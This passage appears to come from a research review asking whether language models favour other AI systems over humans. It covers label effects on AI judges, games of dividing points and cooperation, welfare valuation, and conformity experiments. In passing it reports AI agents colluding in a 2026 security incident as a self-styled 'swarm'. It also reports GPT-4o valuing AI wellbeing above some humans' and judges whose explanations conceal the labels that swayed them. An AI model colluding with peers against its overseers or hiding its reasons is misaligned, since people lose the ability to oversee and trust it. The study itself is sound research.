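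The effect was smaller and less uniform in a follow-up with 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a standard style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and also raised novelty and excitement scores, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple self-promotion would not explain that drop. Perhaps a plan that looks bolder also looks harder to carry out.

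### Liking the AI's text and distrusting its name

A judge can prefer AI-written text and still hold an AI label against it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, showed this with 150 health questions. Human professionals had answered each one, and GPT-4o wrote a second answer of similar length and format. The researchers labelled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", truly or falsely, and asked 40 people without medical training and eight models how much they trusted it on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the people's average ratings:

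| Real author | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted an answer more when it was labelled as human-written, but under either label they trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. When the labels were true, the human label helped the professionals, but the text had a larger effect, so people still trusted GPT-4o's answers more, by 3.78 to 3.67.

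All eight models gave higher ratings to answers labelled as human-written, in most cases by a statistically significant margin. All eight also rated GPT-4o's answers significantly higher than the professionals'. But people preferred GPT-4o's answers too, so those answers may have been clearer. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of labels than about AI-AI bias.

Models and people differ more sharply on fiction when neither is told who wrote it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI stories under this condition. People rated the two sets about equally on most of 11 qualities, but the model judge gave every AI story a perfect score on several of them, including originality and creativity. In the Queneau tests, models went from no preference to a strong preference for the human passage once they saw true labels.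 A judge's preference without labels therefore doesn't predict its preference with them. This applies to the models that chose products described by AI, since their prompts didn't identify the author.

Sun and colleagues also examined the internal workings of several open models as the models rated answers. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words, was denser on the label than on the answer, especially when the label was "human". The models' ratings were less certain under the AI label. The researchers report that these patterns accompany the label effect, but don't claim that the patterns cause it.

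### One credential among many

The word "human" in a prompt may affect a model's judgment much as the word "qualified" does. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each pair, the prompt stated where each text came from. The researchers swapped the stated sources and measured how many percentage points the judges' choices shifted.

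On creative writing, the label "human" gained between 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 45 points (Gemma 3 27B) over the label "large language model". On factual answers, it gained only 6 or 7 points with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B as judges. Marioriyad and colleagues describe a ranking with experts first, then humans, language models and unknown sources, but the top and bottom of this ranking have less support than the middle. The evidence on experts comes from GPT-4o, where "expert" gained 18 points over an unknown source and "human" gained 7. A language model gained only 2 to 4 points over an unknown source in the two judges with published figures.

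Labels unrelated to AI often mattered more. Dating one creative text to 2025 and the other to 1950 moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices 71 points towards the newer one. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated moved Qwen3 235B's choices by 74 points. The author's gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects. The judges thus respond to many signs of status or relevance, which can explain the penalty for the "AI" label without any special attitude towards AI systems.

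At most 2% of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels that named a human, an expert or a language model as the source, even when swapping those labels had changed many verdicts. Some judges mentioned other labels more often, but not consistently. Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers but in only 13% for creative writing, where that label strongly affected its choices. A judge's explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether a label affected its verdict.

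### A name in the filename

The most recent models in these experiments show a much smaller preference for human names. Popov (*Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in a document from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service that passed the requests to the models removed filenames.

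Judges usually scored a text higher under a human name than under an AI name, but not always. In the larger of two studies, three judges scored 90 texts written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and each judge scored every text 12 times under each of eight filenames. All three gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under AI names. The other study used four documents that Popov had written. Sol and Argon again gave lower scores under AI names than under a neutral filename or "Sergey", by 0.09 and 0.20 points, but Sonnet gave scores 0.12 points higher under the AI names.

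Popov also measured how each judge scored texts by its own company's model when the filename didn't name an author. Argon scored those texts 0.55 points higher than expected from the judge's strictness and the writer's quality, and Sol scored them 0.34 higher, while Sonnet scored them 0.28 lower. In this study, the text affected the scores more than the names did. The differences found without names could come from style, since the texts kept their original wording.

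Adding the judge's own company's name to such a text, instead of a competitor's, gained 0.16 points from Argon and 0.02 from Sol. Sonnet's difference was also 0.02 and not statistically significant. This makes it possible to estimate where a judge's own name ranks against a human one. If Argon's general penalty of 0.127 for AI names also applied to its own company's texts, then

- the two competitors' names would score about 0.18 points below human names
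- its own name would score about 0.02 points below them.

Argon would then treat its own name almost like a human one, and only the other AI systems would pay a penalty.

These averages combine very different results for different documents, so a single document can give a very misleading picture of a model's bias. Among Popov's own texts, Sonnet scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under a competitor's, but a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher. The way the model receives the text can also matter. In the main experiment, Claude's name raised the average mark for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a check where Sonnet opened the same text as an uploaded file, the name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

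### Tasks where the author hardly matters

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. People rated these faulty comments higher when the label said "human" (3.35 on average) than when it said "AI" (2.53). GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same ratings whatever the label, with no reliable difference between any two labels. Different styles of prompt did not change this.

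Names also made little difference in a computer security task. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok choose security measures to block an attack, then grade one another's plans on a six-point scale. When the researchers swapped the names on the plans, each judge saw a competitor's plan labelled as its own. Compared with anonymous grading, this raised ChatGPT's grades by 0.33 points and Claude's by 0.11, and lowered Gemini's by 0.26 and Grok's by 0.19, for an average change of zero.

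The same judges, who had ignored a competitor's name, responded to a direct claim about quality. When Malacaria and Zhang called a deliberately bad plan the "optimal defender", its average grade rose by 1.68 points, from 1.76 to 3.44.

The age of the models can't explain why the results differ so much, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested in both the health and the fallacy experiments and rated text labelled as human higher only in the health experiment. The two experiments also asked different questions. Sun and colleagues asked how far the judge trusted an answer, which can reasonably depend on its source. Nahar and colleagues asked whether an argument was logical, and that doesn't depend on who makes it. They likewise conclude that sensitivity to labels may depend on the task and the model.

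Labels also seem to matter more when judging the text depends more on taste. This would explain why the human label helped creative writing more than factual answers. A strict rule can only settle the judgment if the judge can check it, so the exercise without the letter "e" is not necessarily an exception.

The format of the test also matters. A judge choosing between two labelled texts sees "human" and "AI" side by side, while a judge scoring one text sees only one label. Choosing also turns a small bonus for one label into a large shift in the results when the texts are close in quality. Suppose a judge's blind scores for 100 pairs differ by anything from half a point in favour of the human text to half a point in favour of the AI text, spread evenly. If the judge then adds 0.1 to whichever text is labelled human, the AI text wins 40 pairs with true labels, because it wins only where it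 was ahead by more than 0.1. With swapped labels it wins 60, because it loses only where it was behind by more than 0.1. The bonus of a tenth of a point therefore moves the result by 20 percentage points. The shift of 34 percentage points in the Queneau test and the tenth of a point in Popov's may be closer than they look.

Finally, a model's name gives little information to a judge that doesn't recognise the name as its own. The phrase "your own selection" makes the connection explicit, which may be why it affected all ten judges while the swapped names in the security task had no consistent effect.

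### Solidarity or deference?

The label "AI" usually lowered a text's score or had no effect, whereas it should raise the score if models saw AI systems as "us" and humans as "them". In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, eight of the ten judges scored lists lower when they were labelled as the work of "another language model" than when they had no label. The judges in these experiments favoured texts attributed to a human or to the judge itself. The one clear exception is Sonnet's scoring of Popov's four documents, but Sonnet scored the 90 AI-written texts lower when they carried AI names.

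A defender of the solidarity view can reply that labelled tests measure what models have learned to say about AI. Developers train models on human ratings, and Haverals and Martin suggest that this teaches models to defer to people when a prompt states who wrote each text. They add that the words "AI-generated" may often appear next to criticism in the training text. Sun and colleagues raise the related possibility that models pick up the raters' habit of trusting human authors.

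Models do express such deference when asked directly. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all eight models reported more trust in human experts than in algorithms. They reported even less trust in an "LLM agent" than in a plain algorithm.

Simple imitation of human raters doesn't explain all the results. The models' shift in the Queneau test was two and a half times as large as people's, and on the exercise without the letter "e", models and people shifted in opposite directions. Training may have exaggerated the human habit, or separately taught models to be modest about AI. None of these experiments compared a chat model with the version from before its training on human ratings. If deference comes from that training, the earlier version should show a much weaker preference for the human label.

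The reply weakens the case against solidarity. A model trained to defer might favour text labelled as human and still favour AI authors when the text is unlabelled, much as people can hide a prejudice they act on. But the reply is not evidence of solidarity, because a preference for AI prose would produce the same choices on unlabelled text without any loyalty to AI.

A better test would hint at the author through an incidental detail instead of a label. Researchers could add one sentence to identical texts, mentioning either a childhood memory or the limits of the writer's training data, and ask the judge only about the quality of the argument. If models defer to humans because a label prompts them to, the human advantage should shrink or reverse. Popov's use of filenames partly meets this standard, since the instructions never mentioned authorship. Human names kept a small advantage on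 the AI-written texts.

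## How models treat humans and other AIs when dividing resources or cooperating

Scoring a text is a weak test of a model's loyalty to other AIs, because the judge gives up nothing by giving a high score and the author usually gains nothing from it. If models count other AI systems as their own kind, they should also favour them over humans when dividing points, choosing whom to trust or deciding whether to help.

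### Dividing points between arbitrary groups

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues gave a minimal-group task to 64 AI agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In one condition, they split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the other, they put all 64 in one group and told them in the prompt that everyone in the second group was human.

Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table with two rows, one for each recipient. In one table, column 1 gives the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gives them 12 each, and column 13 gives the first 7 and the second 18. The agent never gave itself points and knew only each recipient's group. When the recipients came from different groups, the member of the agent's own group was in the first row, so choosing a low-numbered column favoured the agent's own group.

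There were three versions of the table, which differed in what favouritism cost the other group. In the high-cost version, giving one recipient 2 more points usually took 4 from the other. The equal-cost version took one point for each point given, and the low-cost version usually took 2 points for every 4 given. As a baseline, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group. These are the average columns they chose:

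| Cost to the other group | Other group AI: own against other | Other group AI: two from own group | Other group human: own against other | Other group human: two from own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| Equal | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| Low | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

When both groups were AIs, the agents favoured their own group in all three versions. With equal costs, the average choice was close to column 4, which gives the agent's own group 15 points and the other group 9. In the high-cost version, the agents accepted a smaller combined total, since columns 4 and 5 add up to −3 and −1 points, while column 7 adds up to zero. The teenagers in the original experiments made a similar sacrifice to put their own group ahead. The low-cost result is harder to interpret, because the total rises from −4 in the middle to 5 at either end, and some agents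 may simply have wanted the larger total.

Position bias doesn't explain the favouritism. The agents chose columns near the middle when both recipients belonged to the same group, and swapping the rows of the equal-cost table didn't change which group they favoured.

The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human, and the agents didn't favour the humans either. Group identification predicts stronger favouritism in this case, since a division between AIs and people should matter more than a random split. Wang and colleagues add that the change depends on the agent believing that its counterpart is human.

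They suggest that models learn favouritism between groups from human writing and, separately, a norm of treating humans fairly. The favouritism among AIs could have other causes. The prompts described the agents as students at the same school, so the model may have been acting as students would. It may also have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its result. The agents kept notes on their decisions, and their favouritism grew during the session, so later choices may have followed the earlier notes.

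The design also does not show which membership would have more influence if the two conflicted. Suppose an agent in Group A divides points between a human in Group A and an AI in Group B. An agent that follows the arbitrary label should favour the human, and one that identifies with AI systems should favour the AI.

### "We" and "they" in human writing

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that models absorb group favouritism from text. The researchers had 77 models, including GPT-4, complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", then used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

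Of the 56 models tested with just those opening words, all but four wrote more positively about "we", and all but six wrote more negatively about "they". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "they". In human writing from the web collections that developers use to train models, the figures were 68% and 70%.

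Training several small models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats increased their bias. The advantage of "we" in positive sentences rose from 86% to 361%, and the excess of negative sentences about "they" rose from 83% to 550%. When the researchers removed positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the posts before training the smallest GPT-2 model, its bias stayed close to the original level or fell below it.

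The study measured the tone of the sentences, not whom "we" referred to. In its published examples, the models use "we" as people do, in one case for a group of talented young people and in another for an organisation apologising for an inconvenience. A model can therefore reproduce the favouritism of human groups without counting itself a member of any group, human or AI. The agents in the minimal-group task may have done the same with "Group A" and "Group B".

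Models showed less of both biases after developers trained them further on human preferences. Today's chat models have all had such training, so the figures for the older models probably overstate the bias in current ones.

### Trusting and outguessing a partner

In the trust game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player may return some of it or keep it all. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play the first role and varied the description of the second player. Most of the models sent more to a human than to an AI agent. Vicuna-33B sent $0.40 more to a human, and $0.84 less to an AI agent, than to a player whose identity was not stated.

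The models were playing human characters with their own personal descriptions, so they may have sent more to humans because humans belonged to their characters' group. This apparent preference for humans is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats humans when it acts as an AI.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had models play as themselves in a game where every player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random and average 50, the best guess is about 33. If the others all work this out, the best guess is 22, and players who expect everyone to continue this reasoning without limit will choose 0.

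Each of 28 models played 50 times against each of three types of opponent: "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". For 21 of the models, the typical guess was lower against AIs than against humans, with a group median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Their typical guess against "AI models like you" was on average about one point lower than against other AIs. Kim concludes that these 21 models are self-aware and rank themselves as the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans.

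The guesses suggest that the models expect AIs to reason further than people, but a model could hold this belief without self-awareness, just as a person can expect a computer to be good at arithmetic. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) had people play the same game for £3 against ChatGPT and Claude, and found that people also expect these opponents to be rational. A low guess isn't evidence that a model favours other AIs, because only the closest guess wins and guessing low doesn't help them.

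### Playing against one's own name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more with a partner they believe to be the same model. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly, so a player's earnings for the round were

earnings = 10 − own contribution + 0.8 × (both contributions)

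Each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. The players' combined earnings are highest when both contribute everything, but each player individually earns more by contributing nothing.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name. The effect of the name depended on the other instructions in the prompt, whereas a preference for their own kind should have raised contributions under all of them. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less to a partner with their own name, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points a round. When GPT-4o was given this instruction and Claude was told to maximise its own earnings, the name lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.0 points and raised Claude's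 by 3.9. When neither player had such an instruction, the name changed contributions by at most half a point.

One explanation is that the models predicted that a copy of themselves would behave differently from an unknown AI. A model told to be selfish might cooperate because its copy might do the same, while a model told to be generous might guard against a trap. The repeated instructions may have encouraged suspicion. Claude sometimes commented on how often the prompt restated the rules, and once counted the "SEVENTH reminder" that it was playing against Claude Sonnet 4.

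Long and Teplica then reworded the rules, stopped repeating them and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and several changed direction. The experiment had no human partner, so it can't show whether the models would have treated a person better or worse.

### Cooperating out of self-interest

A model might also cooperate with similar AIs because it expects to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are so alike that they always make the same choice, they can only earn 3 each or 1 each, so both do better by cooperating.

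In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, using a score from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. With only 10 trials for each score, the exact rates are uncertain.

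Some of the models' written reasoning treats the score as the probability b that the other player will make the same choice. Most often, these models assume that a player who doesn't match them will defect. With the payoffs above, the expected earnings are then

cooperate: 3 × b + 0 × (1 − b) = 3b

defect: 1 × b + 1 × (1 − b) = 1

Cooperating earns more than defecting when b is above one third. In a few cases, the models assume instead that a player who doesn't match them will do the opposite. Defecting then earns b + 5 × (1 − b), and cooperating earns more only when b is above five sevenths, or about 71%.

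This reasoning requires no concern for the other player. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own gain was important in every setting, while the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that cooperation depended on the expectation of shared reasoning, not on the model's identity. A self-interested player of this kind should therefore cooperate just as readily with a human who reasons the same way.

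When Kundu and colleagues let models read each other's reasoning and judge for themselves how similar they were, the models consistently rated each other as highly similar and cooperated more reliably. This could look like solidarity among AIs, but models that don't care about other AIs could still cooperate more with them than with humans if they assume that other AIs think as they do and humans don't.

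### Betting on experts and algorithms

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* found that its eight models reported more trust in human experts than in algorithms. It also had each model bet an imaginary $100 on either an expert or an algorithm, after showing it ten past predictions by each and the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that judged only by performance would have bet on each equally often.

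The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no choice in the rest. When the researchers called both predictors algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the preference came from describing one as human and the other as an algorithm.

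This is the clearest result against humans in these experiments, but poor evidence of loyalty to AI. An algorithm that predicts exam results is not much like a chat model, and a belief that algorithms are good at forecasting would produce the same bets. The larger models were also better at choosing the more accurate predictor, which suggests the smaller ones relied on the description because they couldn't compare the records properly.

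The researchers repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The older models' average stated trust had been 5 to 31 points out of 100 higher for the experts than for the algorithm, but in the newer models the average difference was close to zero. Only GPT-5 had a statistically significant difference, and it favoured the algorithm. But all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance. In the betting test, they chose the better predictor much more reliably than the older models did, and their remaining preference for algorithms fell just short of statistical significance.

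The stated preference thus changed direction within about 18 months. The paper suggests that newer training text may be more favourable to AI, or that the models reason better. Either could happen without a change in whether models see themselves as part of a group.

### Valuing the welfare of AIs and humans

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how models trade off the welfare of different people and AI systems. The researchers used each model's choices between outcomes to estimate utilities, which are numbers for how strongly the model prefers each outcome. For each kind of good, they fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. They could then calculate how many units of one good were worth as much to the model as a given quantity of another.

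Suppose the curves for two groups are

utility of helping N people in group A = ln N

utility of helping N people in group B = ln N + 0.69

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, helping one person in group B has the same utility as helping two in group A. By this method, GPT-4o's choices imply that it values its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

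This result comes the closest of those on dividing resources to showing a preference for AIs over people. But it concerns "some humans" rather than humans in general. The comparisons included specific individuals, and a model may have learned to rate a particular person poorly. The choices were also hypothetical, so they don't establish that GPT-4o would sacrifice a person's interests for an AI's in practice.

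*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five newer models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven realistic working environments. In one, the model managed another AI that was receiving abusive comments on its code. In another, it could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that a second AI could work. The researchers recorded how often the model comforted, helped or protected the other AI.

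All five models did so at least sometimes, Claude most often on average, but their behaviour varied with the setting. Grok almost never comforted another AI but was the most willing to give up computing time. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted an AI they were managing in 43% of cases, but supported a struggling AI of equal rank in only 14%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managing the other AI may create a sense of responsibility for it.

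The researchers also varied which model they said the other AI was. Claude and Gemini treated members of their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged across the settings, these differences were at most 13 percentage points. A general loyalty to AI would not produce either pattern. Claude and Gemini may identify with their own family, but Cassel and colleagues point out that a model may also have better reason to trust a model from its own family, because it can expect that model to reason as it does.

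Every recipient in this study was an AI, so the results can't show that models put AIs ahead of people. Developers train models to be helpful and kind, and a model that comforts an upset AI might comfort an upset person just as often or more. Cassel and colleagues, who are connected with Claude's developer, Anthropic, also caution that what looks like concern may have another cause, such as a general aversion to anything that resembles harm.

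The same caution applies to a recent security incident. AI agents took part in it partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. Cassel and colleagues note that the agents may have regarded the whole group as a single self, in which case they were not making sacrifices for others. The agents may also have been carrying over a habit of teamwork from their training. Cassel and colleagues add that nobody has yet established a link between concern for other AIs and collusion in current models.

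### Role-play, wording and trained courtesy

Many of these experiments reuse instructions written for human participants, which puts the model in a human role. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was a volunteer in a social experiment and that its neighbours in a network were humans. They report that describing the neighbours as human substantially affected the models' behaviour, but give no figures for the change. The models were meant to imitate people, so even a large effect would be weak evidence of how an AI treats humans when it acts as itself. The researchers also replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with the colours green and brown, so that the models would be less likely to recognise a well-known game and play it from memory.

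Small changes in wording can affect a model's choices as much as the partner's identity does. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether a game was presented as, for example, diplomacy or an interaction with a casual friend. Some models in the similarity experiment cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Mentioning similarity may suggest to a model that it is supposed to cooperate, and mentioning that a partner is human may have a similar effect. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which studies how models share money with a powerless recipient, repeats each test with several system prompts and neutral rewordings to address this problem.

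Training in courtesy may make models generous to everyone, which would hide any preference between humans and AIs. This effect is hard to control for. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared models with people in strategic games, and found that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretically optimal strategy. In one of these studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. However, the newer models tested by Kundu and colleagues nearly always defected unless the prompt mentioned similarity.

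Courtesy aimed specifically at humans could cancel out a preference for AIs and produce the equal treatment that Wang and colleagues observed. Comparing a model with a version that lacks the courtesy training would help test this. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included two Llama models that others had altered to weaken their alignment training, and these cooperated at different rates from the originals. But every neighbour in that experiment was supposedly human, so the difference could reflect a change in how the models treat only people or everyone.

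## Whether these preferences amount to group identification

The case that language models treat AI systems as their own group rests on four premises:

1. Models favour AI-written text by more than its quality justifies.
2. Judging error, familiarity, shared training and self-recognition do not account for this preference.
3. The preference attaches to the category "AI", and not to a style of writing or to the judge itself.
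4. The judge counts itself as a member of that category.

If all four are true, models have at least the beginnings of an in-group. The conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false. For example, a reader can love a kind of novel without caring about the people who write it, and can favour those people without being one of them.

### What supports each premise

There is fairly good evidence that quality alone doesn't explain these preferences. GPT-4's product descriptions appealed far more to models than to people, and in the CV experiment by Xu and colleagues, large models preferred their own rewording of a summary even when their instructions ruled out new information. But few people took part in the human comparison, and most of the apparent favouritism in real peer reviews disappeared when researchers compared reviews of the same paper.

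The evidence against the rival causes is less complete. Judging error can't explain the product result, because both texts described the same product. Self-recognition explains little of it, because Żatuchin found that judges hardly favoured their own descriptions over those by other models. But familiarity and shared training remain possible causes. Żatuchin also cites work by Wu and colleagues, who derived rules for the web content that AI search engines prefer and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of them. Similar training could produce these shared preferences without any group identification.

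Even if an experiment excluded all four causes, group identification would not be the only explanation left. Models could still favour AI-written text because they have learned to prefer polished writing, as search engines seem to, or because they are biased against certain human writers, as Laurito and colleagues suggest.

Most labelled tests are evidence against a preference for the category "AI". In *The human-authorship halo*, models favoured the human label even when the labels were neutral. The agents studied by Wang and colleagues favoured their own group over other AIs but not over humans. Older models did bet on algorithms more often than on human experts, but a belief that algorithms forecast well would explain that.

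### Agreeing with an AI majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, provide better evidence that the label "AI" can work in an AI's favour. They adapted a classic conformity experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer and often repeat it. Twelve open models answered questions after seeing the answers of seven other participants, who had all chosen the same wrong option. The researchers counted how often a model switched from the answer it gave alone to the group's answer.

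This happened in 13.3% of trials when the prompt mentioned no groups. In the other trials, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled the seven participants as members of that group or another.

| Division | Wrong majority from the model's group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
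| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The models followed a wrong AI majority more often than an unlabelled one. They followed a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time and an unlabelled one 13.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to humans may keep them from discounting human opinions, or that the models already assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

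If models identified with AI systems, the division between AIs and humans should affect their preferences more than a random colour does. It affected them less. The gap between the two columns is 5.6 points for AIs and humans, compared with 12.2 points for the colours.

The label may also have worked partly as a sign of accuracy. When the researchers called the wrong majority "safety-aligned" and didn't mention the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%, higher than for any group in the table. This doesn't explain the effect of the colours, which don't indicate accuracy, so the models do seem to reproduce some human group behaviour. But their own group influenced them much less than it influences people. In a 1990 experiment, people's conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong majority came from their own group. A single dissenter who gives the right answer also makes people much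 less likely to conform, whereas a dissenter from the other group made the models follow their own group's wrong answer more often, in 21.4% of trials on average, although this effect was smallest for the division between AIs and humans.

When the models reasoned before answering, conformity without groups fell to 6.7%, and the effect of an AI majority was no longer statistically significant. Reasoning also helped the models solve the questions, so any influence had less chance to change their answers.

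The prompt described some participants as AI assistants "like you", so the experiment can't show that models count themselves as members of the group "AI" without being told to. The colour results show that models readily act on whatever group membership the prompt gives them.

An event outside the laboratory comes closer to group identification. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents involved called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another to follow the group's norms. This looks like a group identity that the agents developed themselves. But these agents were working together, so their loyalty to the group doesn't imply loyalty to AI systems in general.

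### Human liking also grows from familiarity

In people, familiarity and identity may be connected, because liking often begins with mere familiarity. Explaining a preference by familiarity therefore may not rule out identity. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, opens with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The professor said the other students' attitude changed from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship, although they didn't know who was in the bag.

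The psychologist Robert Zajonc tested the idea on 72 people, using 12 invented words that he said were Turkish. Each participant saw and pronounced some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and never saw two of them. They then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The words shown most often varied between participants, so the result could not be due to some words sounding more pleasant. People who had seen a word more often rated it better, and this held for all 12 words. Each doubling of exposure improved the rating by roughly the same amount, so the early repetitions mattered most. The effect also appeared with Chinese-looking characters that participants only looked at, so easier pronunciation was not the cause. Later studies summarised in *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* found it for faces and for people participants met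 during an experiment.

One explanation resembles the familiarity account of judges. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) argues that people like things more when they can process them easily. In one experiment it reviews, participants saw pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline that appeared too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* reports that people found shapes prettier when they contrasted more with the background, and liked images more when they stayed on the screen for longer, so repetition isn't necessary. Zajonc (2001), however, held that ease of processing could not account for the effect of exposure.

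People also stop relying on the feeling when they have another explanation for it. Reber and colleagues describe participants who heard background music and learned that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. These participants no longer rated easier pictures more highly. Telling models to ignore who wrote a CV likewise reduced their preference for AI-written summaries, but that doesn't show that the models have feelings to reinterpret.

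These findings weaken the argument in one respect. If human attachments can grow out of familiarity, evidence that a judge prefers predictable text doesn't rule out that it could become attached to other AIs. It might come to favour the AIs whose text it finds easy to read.

But the human research also shows that people can like something without sharing a group with it, as Zajonc's participants did when they came to like invented words. In the minimal-group experiments, people favoured strangers they had never seen and with whom they shared only a group name. Familiarity may help a group to form, but it is not the same as membership, and membership does not require it.

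### Prejudice triggered by style

A second argument against choosing between artifact and identity is that style can stand in for a group. An employer who never mentions ethnicity may still reject applicants with a certain accent. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

The study compared African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, with standard American English. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners hear the same content in two accents and describe the speakers. They gave the models pairs of tweets instead. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner had the same meaning in standard English. A prompt then asked what a person who says this tends to be like,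 without mentioning race. The researchers compared the probability of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after each version. For example, if "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect and 1% after standard English, it is twice as likely after the dialect.

The 12 models included versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They associated the dialect with words more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, including those from the 1930s. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant".

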